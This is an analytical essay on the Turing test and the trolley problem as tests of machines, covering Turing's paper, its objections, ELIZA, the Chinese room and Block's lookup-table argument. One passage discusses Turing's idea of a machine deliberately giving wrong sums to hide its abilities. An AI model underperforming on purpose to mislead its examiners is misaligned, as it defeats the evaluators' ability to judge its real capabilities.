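# The Trolley Problem and the Turing Test as Thought Experiments About Machines

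## What are the two thought experiments, and how are they applied to machines?

The Turing test and the trolley problem are thought experiments from twentieth-century philosophy that people now use to argue about machines. The Turing test comes from a 1950 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing, who wanted a clearer question than "Can machines think?". The trolley problem comes from a 1967 essay on abortion by the British philosopher Philippa Foot, who used a runaway tram as one of her examples. Researchers have since turned both into tests. They have computers hold typed conversations with strangers and count how often the strangers mistake the computers for people. They also ask computers to choose whom a runaway vehicle should kill and compare the answers with those people give.

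### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) started from a game for three people that involves no computer. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another. The interrogator knows the two only as X and Y, sends them written questions, and then has to say which is the man. The answers are also written so that their voices don't identify them, ideally over a teleprinter line between the rooms. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. He might reply to a question about his hair by saying that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can insist that she is the woman, but the man can type the same thing.

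Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. He proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?"

Later in the paper, Turing repeatedly changes who the hidden players are. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four pairings: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, and machine and man. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, describes the simpler form that most people now have in mind, in which a human interrogator has text conversations with a human being and with a computer pretending to be human, and has to work out which is which.

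According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, "the Turing test" most properly refers to Turing's own proposal, though people also use it more loosely. Here, "imitation game" means the game in Turing's paper, and "Turing test" means any practical experiment modelled on it.

### The switch and the footbridge

A trolley case is an imagined choice between letting several people die and causing the death of fewer, with the outcome of each option given. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem and gave its two best-known cases their standard form.

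In Thomson's version of the switch case, from *The Trolley Problem* (1985), you are walking beside a trolley track. A trolley is heading for five workmen; its brakes have failed and its driver has fainted. Next to you is a switch that would turn the trolley onto a side track, where one workman is standing. None of the six can get out of the way. May you throw the switch? Thomson thought that you may, and Joshua Greene reports in *Moral Dilemmas and the "Trolley Problem"* that most people say yes.

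In the footbridge case, you are standing on a bridge over the track, between the oncoming trolley and the five workmen. Only a very heavy weight in its path will stop the trolley, and the only one available is a very large man leaning over the railing beside you. A small shove would send him onto the track, killing him but saving the five. Everyone Thomson asked about this case told her that you may not push him.

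In both the switch and bridge cases, one person dies and five live if you act. This is awkward for utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good and harm they produce, because the two cases as described are the same by that measure. Deontological ethics holds that some acts are wrong even when they produce the better outcome, so it can treat the cases differently. Thomson cites two well-known expressions of this idea. Immanuel Kant's rule is that you must never treat a person as a means only. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark is that rights "trump" utilities, meaning that doing the most good is not enough to justify infringing somebody's right.

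Thomson tried to explain the difference with a test for whether you are using someone: if the one person had vanished just before you acted, could you still have saved the five? You could at the switch, since an empty side track serves just as well, but not on the bridge, where you need the man's body. Thomson later rejected this plausible explanation by making a small change to the layout of the track. People give the verdicts easily but find the principle behind them hard to state.

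### Three uses of an imagined case

In a thought experiment, roughly as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes it, you imagine a situation, let it run or change something in it, see what happens, and draw a conclusion. One of its examples comes from the Roman poet Lucretius, who imagines someone throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, that was not the edge. If it bounces back, it was stopped by something beyond the supposed edge, which must itself be in space. Lucretius concludes that space is infinite. The argument fails because a space can be finite and still have no edge, as a circle is for anything that can only move along it.

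Lucretius used his imagined spear to try to prove something, and it counts for or against a general claim much as a laboratory result would. People also use imagined cases to draw out intuitions, that is, to find out what someone judges before applying any theory. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called certain thought experiments "intuition pumps" and complained that philosophers often abuse them, since the intuitions they draw out may be prejudice and faulty common sense. Sometimes an imagined case becomes the template for a practical test, in which somebody builds the situation, or something near it, runs it on real participants and records the result. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) quotes the physicist Ernst Mach's remark that "thought experiment often precedes and prepares physical experiments".

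Turing introduced the imitation game as part of an argument. He expected readers to ask why it shouldn't be tried straight away, with the computers that existed in 1950, a number of interrogators and some statistics. His short answer was that he was asking "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well", not whether existing ones would. Counting the interrogators' wrong guesses in 1950 could not have settled that question. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, accordingly reads the game as an illustration within a larger argument, and takes its shifting versions as a sign of that.

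But Turing also forecast that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) rightly separates this figure from Turing's criterion, which was the comparison with the man and the woman. The forecast does, however, include a time limit and a number, and Gonçalves observes that promoters of practical tests took up this passage.

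*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) is an example of the game's later use as a template. The machines it tested were mostly language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to continue text and usually trained further to follow instructions. The interrogators were undergraduates and participants recruited online. The win rate was the share of games in which the interrogator, faced with a machine and a real person, picked the machine as the human, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 73% when given a persona prompt, an instruction to pretend to be a particular kind of person.

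*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) describes the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men on one and one man on the other. Foot compares the driver to a judge faced with rioters who hold five hostages and want a culprit for a crime. The judge can prevent the bloodshed only by framing an innocent person and having him executed. Both would sacrifice one life to save five, yet we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most of us find the judge's plan appalling.

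Foot used the two cases to test the doctrine of double effect, the view that harm foreseen as a side effect can be permissible where the same harm, intended as a means, is not. The doctrine fits both verdicts because the judge's plan requires the innocent man's death, while the driver's plan would work even if the workman lived. If the workman found a foothold at the side of the tunnel and survived, the driver would not climb down and kill him. Foot had once thought the arguments for the doctrine conclusive, but the essay proposes a different explanation of the verdicts.

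Foot and Thomson did not use the trolley problem to test the driver. Half a century later, in an online experiment called the Moral Machine, millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare, with software in place of the tram driver. Anyone can now give a language model similar dilemmas and measure how often its choices match people's.

Turning an argument into a test requires adding details that the argument left out. Gonçalves points out that Turing never mentioned how many interrogators a sound statistical conclusion would need. The gap is larger for trolley cases. Foot and Thomson took the verdicts as more or less agreed and asked what could justify them, so a test that scores only the verdicts leaves out the question they were trying to answer.

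Another difficulty is that the trolley problem stipulates its outcomes. Foot remarked that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would be killed, but she set this uncertainty aside because it would have confused her comparison. That was fair for her purpose, but it may be less so for finding out how a machine will handle situations whose outcomes are not known in advance.

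### What a machine can do and what it will do

Turing listed telling right from wrong among the things that people of his day said a machine could never do. He gave page numbers for the items he meant to discuss further, but none for this one. The subject is now called machine ethics, the study of how machines could make, or be built to respect, moral judgements. It overlaps with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend, but the two are separate because a system could faithfully serve a user whose aims are immoral.

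In both fields, it matters a good deal whether an AI system only gives answers or is an agent, which takes actions with tools over many steps. A language model given the switch case only writes about a switch, whereas an agent might control one.

Turing's paper contains an illustration of the difference between what a system can do and what it is disposed to do. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds, the respondent answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but fourteen pages later he explains that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine. Such a machine can add correctly but is disposed to get some sums wrong in the game, so an examiner who had only the transcript would underrate its arithmetic.

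Instructions can also change the result substantially. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 73% with the persona prompt and 36% without it. Which figure counts as the model's score depends on whether you want to know what it can be prompted to do or what it does under a particular instruction.

With moral questions, the opposite error is more likely. If a language model given the footbridge case writes that nobody may push the man, it has shown that it can produce the answer most people approve of. But one written reply is weak evidence of the model's dispositions, including whether it would stick to that answer as an agent with a task to finish, when nobody has posed the matter as a dilemma.

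### Why the two belong together

Each thought experiment lets people replace a question about machines that they do not know how to answer with a small staged situation whose outcome they can score. Turing did this openly, calling the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and offering the game instead. Nobody used the trolley problem this way in 1967 or 1985. Later, people who wanted to know whether a machine is moral, or could be trusted to act as if it were, found that they could at least ask it about the switch.

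The two thought experiments are scored differently. In a Turing test, one of the hidden participants is the machine, so each interrogator is either right or wrong, and the score counts the interrogators' mistakes. A trolley case includes no fact that settles which answer is right, so the scorer has to choose a standard, such as the answer most people give or the one a moral theory requires. A machine that does well by the first standard can do badly by the second.

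In both cases, though, the result is a score for answers given in an artificial setting, and people want to conclude much more from it, either that the machine thinks or that it is safe to leave a decision to it. How much can we learn about the machine from such a score, beyond that it did well in that setting?

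## What did Turing propose, and how did it become a contest?

Turing said little about what a machine would prove by doing well in the imitation game, and his readers have argued about it ever since. He was clearer about why he wanted a game. If "machine" and "think" had to be defined by ordinary usage, he pointed out, "Can machines think?" would have to be answered by something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. The game gave him a question he could put in "relatively unambiguous words".

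Typed answers hide the players' voices and let the interrogator test a player's intellect without marking a machine down for its looks. Turing saw little point in dressing up a thinking machine in artificial flesh. Typing also leaves the interrogator free to ask about almost anything, and Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge and a chess endgame.

Turing saw that the game puts machines at a disadvantage. A man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might fail to pass for a man even if it did something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what people do. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", and answered only that it need not trouble us if somebody builds a machine that plays the game well.

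### The forecasts

Turing forecast that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. This target is fairly modest, because interrogators could still do better than the 50 per cent they would get by guessing, and the machine would need to win only three games in ten. He also forecast that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

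Turing's estimates varied. In a BBC radio talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he made a bolder prediction than the 70 per cent figure. He thought that by the end of the century a machine could probably answer typed questions in a way that made it extremely difficult to guess whether a man or a machine was answering. But in a broadcast discussion in January 1952 he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot cites the 1952 remark to argue that it is a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around the year 2000. The 1951 talk is evidence against this view. Either Turing changed his mind within eight months or he had a harder game in mind in 1952.

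### One computer in place of any machine

Turing's confidence rested on a property of digital computers that he called universality. He described a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it still, and that lights a lamp in one of its three positions. If you know the wheel's position and the lever's setting, you can look up its next position in a table with six entries. Turing called anything that jumps between definite states in this way a "discrete state machine". A digital computer can store such a table, look up each next state and print whatever the machine would have printed. It can therefore mimic any discrete state machine, provided it has enough storage and runs fast enough. If the machine and its mimic were the two hidden players, the interrogator could not tell them apart.

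Turing therefore did not have to consider every possible design of thinking machine. He could ask whether a single computer would play the game well with more storage, more speed and a suitable programme. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he went further and argued that if any machine deserves to be called a brain, so does a digital computer programmed to imitate it. If animal and human brains are a sort of machine, the right programme would make a computer behave like a brain. Turing admitted that this assumes a good deal, including that a brain's behaviour can be predicted by calculation, at least in principle. He noted that the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied this on quantum-mechanical grounds.

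Another objection is that the nervous system, unlike a digital computer, is not a discrete-state machine, since a small change in the size of a nerve impulse may have a large effect. Turing replied that the interrogator could not exploit this difference. His example was a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. If you ask it for the value of π, nobody can predict exactly what it will print. But a digital computer could choose at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with a 55 per cent chance of choosing 3.14, and you would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. To play the game, a computer only needs to give the right sort of answer. This answers the objection as far as the game goes, but it won't persuade anyone who believes that thinking itself depends on the continuous processes.

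### The child machine

Universality does not help in finding the programme. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of programme a day, and he worked out that sixty people might do the job in fifty years "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". At that rate they would write just over 10⁹ digits, the storage he thought the game would need. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested writing a programme that simulates a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets.

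Part of the education would consist of rewards and punishments, signals that make the machine more or less likely to repeat what it has just done. Turing saw that a teacher cannot convey much this way, because each signal carries roughly one piece of information. He gave the example of a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by playing Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", and who would be very sore by the end. So the teacher must also be able to give the machine orders in some language. Turing had taught a simple child machine a few things himself, but he thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

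Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". This helped him answer one of the nine objections that fill the longest part of his paper.

### Lovelace's objection and Jefferson's

Ada Lovelace published notes in 1843 on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and that it could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Turing thought this reasonable on the evidence she had. But the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so if a discrete-state machine can think for itself, the Engine could have mimicked it with enough storage and speed.

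A variant of the objection is that machines can never surprise us. Turing answered that they surprised him all the time, mostly because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He knew this would not silence critics, who could say that the surprise was due to him and did the machine no credit. He made a better point when he argued that people wrongly assume they see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they know it. He had written a small programme for the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to study the replies and predict the next one.

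The learning machine is a stronger answer than any of these, because a teacher who does not know what is going on inside a machine can hardly claim to have put all its ideas there. Lovelace did not write that the Engine could do *only* what we know how to order it to do, and Turing thought that stronger claim was false. In his 1951 talk he compared programming a machine to planting a seed, which grows whether or not the planter understands germination.

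The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in a 1949 lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Turing took this as a denial that his test was valid. He argued that the most extreme form of this view implies that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine. By the same reasoning, the only way to know that another man thinks is to be that man. In practice, we all follow what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

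Turing then imagined an oral examination of the machine that had written the sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Mr Pickwick and Christmas, the machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. Teachers use such examinations to find out whether a pupil understands something or has only memorised it. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call answers this good "an easy contrivance".

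The argument works well against someone who would accept the same answers from a pupil without hesitation. It is weaker against someone who says that we credit other people with minds partly because they are built like us, a reason that does not apply to computers. Turing agreed that consciousness was mysterious, but thought we could answer his question without solving that mystery.

### What would a good score prove?

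In the 1952 broadcast, Turing said that he did not want to define thinking and did not see that people needed to agree on a definition. Yet for a long time readers usually took him to have defined it, so that a machine thinks if and only if it plays the game as well as a person. His biographer Andrew Hodges wrote of an "operational definition", meaning one that defines a thing by how you test for it. The philosopher Jack Copeland rules out this reading in his 2004 edition of Turing's paper. He points out that Turing allowed that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would fail the test, which would be a contradiction if Turing had defined thinking by the test.

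Copeland suggests that passing the test is sufficient for thinking but not necessary, just as anyone who breathes spontaneously is alive but someone may be alive without doing so. Copeland adds that Turing needed the sufficient condition to hold only in the actual world. The philosopher Ned Block is usually credited with the objection that we can imagine a machine passing by looking up every reply in an astronomically large table, but nobody could build one that answered in a reasonable time.

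In 1976 James Moor proposed a weaker view, that passing a rigorous version of the test would be good inductive evidence of a machine's intelligence. Later evidence could change our minds, for example if the machine did brilliantly in one game and badly in the next ten. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, objects that this leaves out what Turing thought intelligence was. In a 1948 report, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself.

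The same report describes an early form of the game that used only chess. A rather poor player plays against someone in another room, who is either a second poor player or a mathematician following a chess-playing procedure with pencil and paper. The first player may find it quite hard to tell which opponent he has. Turing said he had tried something like this. Proudfoot concludes that, for Turing, a machine's intelligence lay partly in how observers respond to it, and that there was no fact independent of observers for Moor's evidence to support.

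This seems to go too far. Turing wrote "as much by" our state of mind "as by" the properties of the object, so those properties still matter a great deal, and a series of games could give us evidence about them. Moor's reading is also the easiest to apply to an actual experiment, because it allows a result to be evidence without being conclusive.

Gonçalves argued in 2024 and again in November 2025 that the game is less a test than a device for arguing with particular critics. He points out that the game and its conditions take up little more than three pages of a 28-page paper, while the objections and the learning machine take up more than eighteen. Before the summer of 1949, Turing had been content to use chess as a first trial of machine intelligence. Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi were not impressed by chess, which is bound by rules, and insisted on language, so Turing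 based the game on language.

Even the use of a man and a woman in the game may be a reply to Jefferson. He had imagined putting a mechanical turtle next to a real one, and expected the real one to expose the fake, because he thought that sex hormones cause male and female behaviour. On Gonçalves's account, Turing answered with a game in which a man imitates a woman although his body is different. If he is right, each change in the game is a concession to an opponent, and the philosopher Karl Popper said that imaginary experiments used in an argument should make such concessions.

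This explains the paper's odd shape better than the other readings do. But it doesn't replace them, because even a device in an argument has to show something, and we still want to know what would follow if a machine did well. Turing also evidently thought that somebody could run the test, since he wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described".

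### Did Turing exclude machines built to pass?

In his 2025 article, Gonçalves makes the stronger claim that a machine qualifies for Turing's test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. If so, chatbots written to pass it were never eligible. He quotes two passages in support.

In the first, from 1950, Turing says that if we prepare a machine for the game by teaching it, "human fallibility" is likely to be "omitted" in a rather natural way, without special "coaching". The word "omitted" is odd here, and Copeland presumes that it is a misprint. Gonçalves keeps it and adds in brackets that the *teaching* omits the fallibility, which the machine picks up by itself. On either reading, Turing is predicting that a taught machine will make human mistakes without anyone arranging it, not setting a rule about which machines may play.

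In the next sentence, which Gonçalves leaves out, Turing tells the reader to reconcile this with an earlier passage. Copeland identifies that passage as the one in which a machine programmed for the game deliberately gets sums wrong to confuse the interrogator. So Turing considered both the mistakes a machine picks up while learning and those its programmers put in, and he did not rule out either. He also wrote that "our problem" was to find out "how to programme these machines to play the game", which suggests that he did not think programming a machine for the game disqualified it.

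In Gonçalves's other passage, Turing warns that a teacher could easily choose a machine's experiences so that they automatically built it up into "a previously intended form", which would be "a gross form of cheating", almost like having a man inside the machine. Gonçalves gives the source as *Can Digital Computers Think?* and cites the typescript at King's College, Cambridge. The Turing Digital Archive's record *AMT/B/5* confirms that this typescript is the talk broadcast on 15 May 1951, but the passage does not appear in that talk. It probably comes from another radio talk of about the same date, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), which Turing gave on the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*.

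The wrong reference is a minor error. The cheating consists in building something into a machine and passing it off as learning. That complaint fairly applies to a programmer who hides ready-made answers in a machine and says it learned them, but not to people who openly teach or programme their machine to win the game.

In the 1952 broadcast, Turing said more or less the opposite of Gonçalves's rule. IEEE Spectrum quotes him as saying that the machine is "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". Proudfoot takes this to include pretending to be a foreigner who knows little of the local language and culture. The chatbot Eugene Goostman later did this, posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy.

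Gonçalves is right that Turing hoped for a machine that learns and had no interest in superficial tricks. But Turing relied on the questioning to expose them. He thought the phrase "easy contrivance" fitted a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet, and such a machine would soon fail the oral examination.

### ELIZA and the Loebner Prize

The American computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was interested in how little a machine needs to impress people. In 1962 he published an article called "How to Make a Computer *Appear* Intelligent", and in 1966 he described a program named ELIZA. In its best-known form, ELIZA played a psychotherapist. It searched each sentence the user typed for keywords and followed fixed rules to turn the sentence into a question or remark, so it could keep a conversation going without any knowledge of the subject. Weizenbaum called the experiment "a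 striking form of Turing's test". Gonçalves thinks this remark changed what people meant by the test. Turing had asked whether a machine could learn enough to hold its own in conversation, and allowed fifty years for it. Weizenbaum had his result within four years because he was asking how easily people can be misled.

They can be misled very easily, and people now call the tendency to imagine intelligence in a computer's behaviour the ELIZA effect. Many critics think it ruins the test. Ball, in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, reports that speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper were nearly unanimous that the test was "pretty meaningless" and always had been. On this view, Turing misjudged people, who readily project minds onto mindless things. At the meeting, the computer scientist Alan Kay compared this to watching a marionette, which moves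 us even though we know it is made of wood.

Gonçalves replies that Turing knew all this. In 1948 Turing had written that playing chess against a machine gives "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive". He still wanted average interrogators, because he expected experts to err in the other direction and be tempted to deny that a task takes intelligence once they could explain how a machine does it. Gonçalves connects this with what people now call the AI effect, the habit of deciding that a task never needed intelligence as soon as a machine can do it.

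Knowing about the tendency to see minds in machines does not necessarily cure it, but the three-player game offers some protection. ELIZA's users talked only to the program, whereas Turing's interrogator also questions a real person. Even an interrogator who sees a mind in both players must still decide which is the human.

Gonçalves says that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who admired Turing and helped found the new field of artificial intelligence, never contemplated a practical Turing test. They took from Turing a goal for the field, which was to make machines behave in ways we would call intelligent in a human.

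In the early 1990s the entrepreneur Hugh Loebner set up an annual prize for chatbots in Turing's name, although it was common knowledge that no existing program could pass Turing's test. PC Therapist, by Joseph Weintraub, a psychology graduate turned programmer, won in each of the first three years. Its name reflects how much it owed to ELIZA. The competition continued into the 2010s and drew many more programs of the same kind. The Royal Society of London sponsored it for a time.

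In a 1967 book, Minsky called Turing's 1950 paper "brilliant" and thought it satisfactorily refuted many of the objections to machine intelligence. He objected to the Loebner Prize, however, and in 1995 he urged Loebner to revoke his "stupid prize", save himself some money and spare everyone an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign". Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford gave a talk entitled "The Turing Test Considered Harmful" the same year.

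## Could a machine pass the Turing test without thinking, or think and fail it?

The organizers of the Loebner Prize did not have to decide what it would mean for a machine to pass, but philosophers had already been arguing about that for a decade. John Searle and Ned Block each described a way to answer every question as well as a person would, and argued that it required no understanding or intelligence. The cognitive scientist Robert French argued that a machine could be very intelligent and still fail, because an interrogator can use questions to detect whether it has lived a human life. You can accept either position without the other. French, for example, believed that any machine that passed would be intelligent.

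### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) started from a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer no, even though this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could do the same because it contained the sort of information people have about restaurants. Searle was happy for psychologists to use such programs as tools, which he called weak AI, but he objected to strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it.

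To test this claim, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He knows no Chinese, and he is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him a second batch, with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first, and then a third, with more English rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and some questions, and the rules a program, but he doesn't know this. Eventually he gets so good at following the rules, and they get so good at writing them, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's.

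The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His English and Chinese answers seem equally good to a reader, but he understands only the English. Because he has the whole program for Chinese and still understands no Chinese, Searle concludes that a computer running the same program understands none either. It lacks intentionality, the feature of a mental state that makes it about something, as a belief can be about hamburgers.

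Researchers at Berkeley argued that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle called this the systems reply. He answered that the man could memorise everything else in the system and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Someone might say that he now has two subsystems in his head, one of which understands Chinese. But Searle thought the two were nothing alike, since the English one knows that the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

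Searle complained that the systems reply begs the question, because the only evidence it offers that the system understands is that the answers are right, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. This is fair, but his own answer has a similar gap. If a man doesn't understand Chinese, it doesn't follow that nothing in him does. He may not know how to regulate his blood sugar, but his body still regulates it. Searle's description of what the Chinese subsystem knows assumes what his opponents deny.

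The robot reply, which came from Yale, is that a computer could understand if it controlled a robot with a television camera and limbs, because its symbols would then be connected to things in the world. Searle first pointed out that anyone who makes this reply has conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. As in his answer to the systems reply, Searle considers whether the man understands, though the reply was about the robot. His answer here therefore succeeds only if that earlier one does.

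Others objected, much as Turing had to Jefferson, that we know other people understand things only from their behaviour. Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He still accepted behaviour as evidence, and admitted that we could not resist attributing intentionality to a robot that behaved just like a person, until we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

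Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines that do. But he held that an artificial thinking machine would need the same causal powers as a brain, and that a program alone could not supply them. He wrote that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched, so there is no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. But a computer that simulates someone adding two numbers does get the sum. The argument works only if understanding is more like rain than addition, and whether it is depends on one's general view of the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's wider target was functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by the material that plays the role.

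### Block's table of conversations

Searle's argument is supposed to apply to every program, but Block's objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) applies only to one way of producing answers. Block was attacking the idea that intelligence can be defined by behaviour, and he began by improving the definition. He removed the interrogator, because some interrogators would reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style and others would accept a mindless one. Weizenbaum's secretary had asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. Under Block's revised definition, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

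He then described a machine with this capacity. There are only finitely many strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour. A large and clever team of programmers picks out every string that makes sense as a conversation in which every second sentence is a reasonable reply. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would have said. The machine stores these strings. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C, and the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

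This machine is intelligent by the proposed definition, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compared the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But he thought that if programmers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own although our parents produced us.

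### How big would the table be?

Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Suppose that at each word of a conversation there are only 10 sensible ways to continue. There are then 100 possible conversations of two words, 1,000 of three words, and 10¹⁰⁰ of 100 words. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10²⁰ conversations.

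Block also described a smaller version in which the stored conversations branch like a tree. The machine needs only one reply to each thing the interrogator might type, so only the interrogator's words multiply the branches. If the interrogator types half of the 100 words, there are 10⁵⁰ branches, about the number of atoms in the Earth. If the conversation is 200 words long, the number is back to 10¹⁰⁰.

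Block's own figure was much larger. He started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences, supposed "utterly arbitrarily" that 10¹⁵ of them made sense, and allowed 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The size of this number didn't worry him, because he was attacking a definition. If a definition of life counts paper clips as alive, you can refute it without saying what life is. In the same way, a definition of intelligence fails if an unintelligent machine could *conceivably* satisfy it, whether or not the machine would fit in the universe.

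This refutes the definition. But if Copeland is right, Turing's claim was only about the actual world, and the size of the table matters a great deal to that claim.

Block also thought that a smaller machine might be good enough in practice. People misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might combine a few stored trees with tricks like ELIZA's. He admitted that these shortcuts only postpone the explosion in size. But for anyone running an actual Turing test, this hybrid is a more serious worry than the full table, because somebody could build it.

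### Shieber's reply

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block is right in principle, but adds that the machine must be able to respond sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. This condition excludes the table. Block had argued that any such condition gives up on judging by behaviour alone, since it concerns what goes on inside the machine. Shieber answers that a conversation can give us very good evidence that the condition holds.

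He takes the idea from computer science, where a prover in an interactive proof convinces a verifier of a claim by answering randomly chosen questions. Suppose the prover claims that two huge networks of points and lines are different, meaning that relabelling the points of one could never produce the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks, scrambles its labels and asks which one it was. If the networks are different, the prover can work out the right answer every time. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly *k* times in a row is 1 in 2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds. The verifier can make the chance of error as small as she likes by adding rounds, though she never gets a proof in the ordinary sense.

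Shieber compares the questions in a Turing test to darts thrown at random at a board that is partly red. If most of the darts land on red, then most of the board is probably red. Suppose a machine counts as having a general capacity if it would answer at least half of all possible questions sensibly, and to pass the test it must answer three-quarters of *k* random questions sensibly. The probability that a machine without the capacity passes is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

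This deals with luck, but Block's machine relies on stored replies, so the argument against it depends on the size calculation. A machine with a general capacity for long conversations must either store an enormous table of replies or work out replies that nobody stored in it. No physical machine can hold the table, so a machine that passes a long enough test must be able to generalise. Shieber (2014) returned to this argument in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*. The argument also strengthens Moor's view that passing is good evidence of intelligence, because it rules out the rival explanation that the machine only looked up its replies.

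But the probabilities are very small only if the darts are thrown at random. Interrogators ask what occurs to them, and many of the same questions occur to most people. A machine with good prepared answers to a few thousand common questions would do much better in casual conversation than across all possible questions, and Block's hybrid would get by this way. An interrogator who wants Shieber's guarantee has to ask questions that nobody could have expected.

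### How does a real model compare?

Language models are far too small to store a table like Block's, though they are sometimes dismissed as giant lookup tables. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, is a useful example because Meta published its size. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, some 6,500 times the storage that Turing thought the game would need. Recording which of 10 possible words comes next takes about 3.3 bits, so a 100-word conversation takes about 332. If the model used all its parameters to store such conversations, it would have room for about 20 billion of the 10¹⁰⁰ in Block's table.

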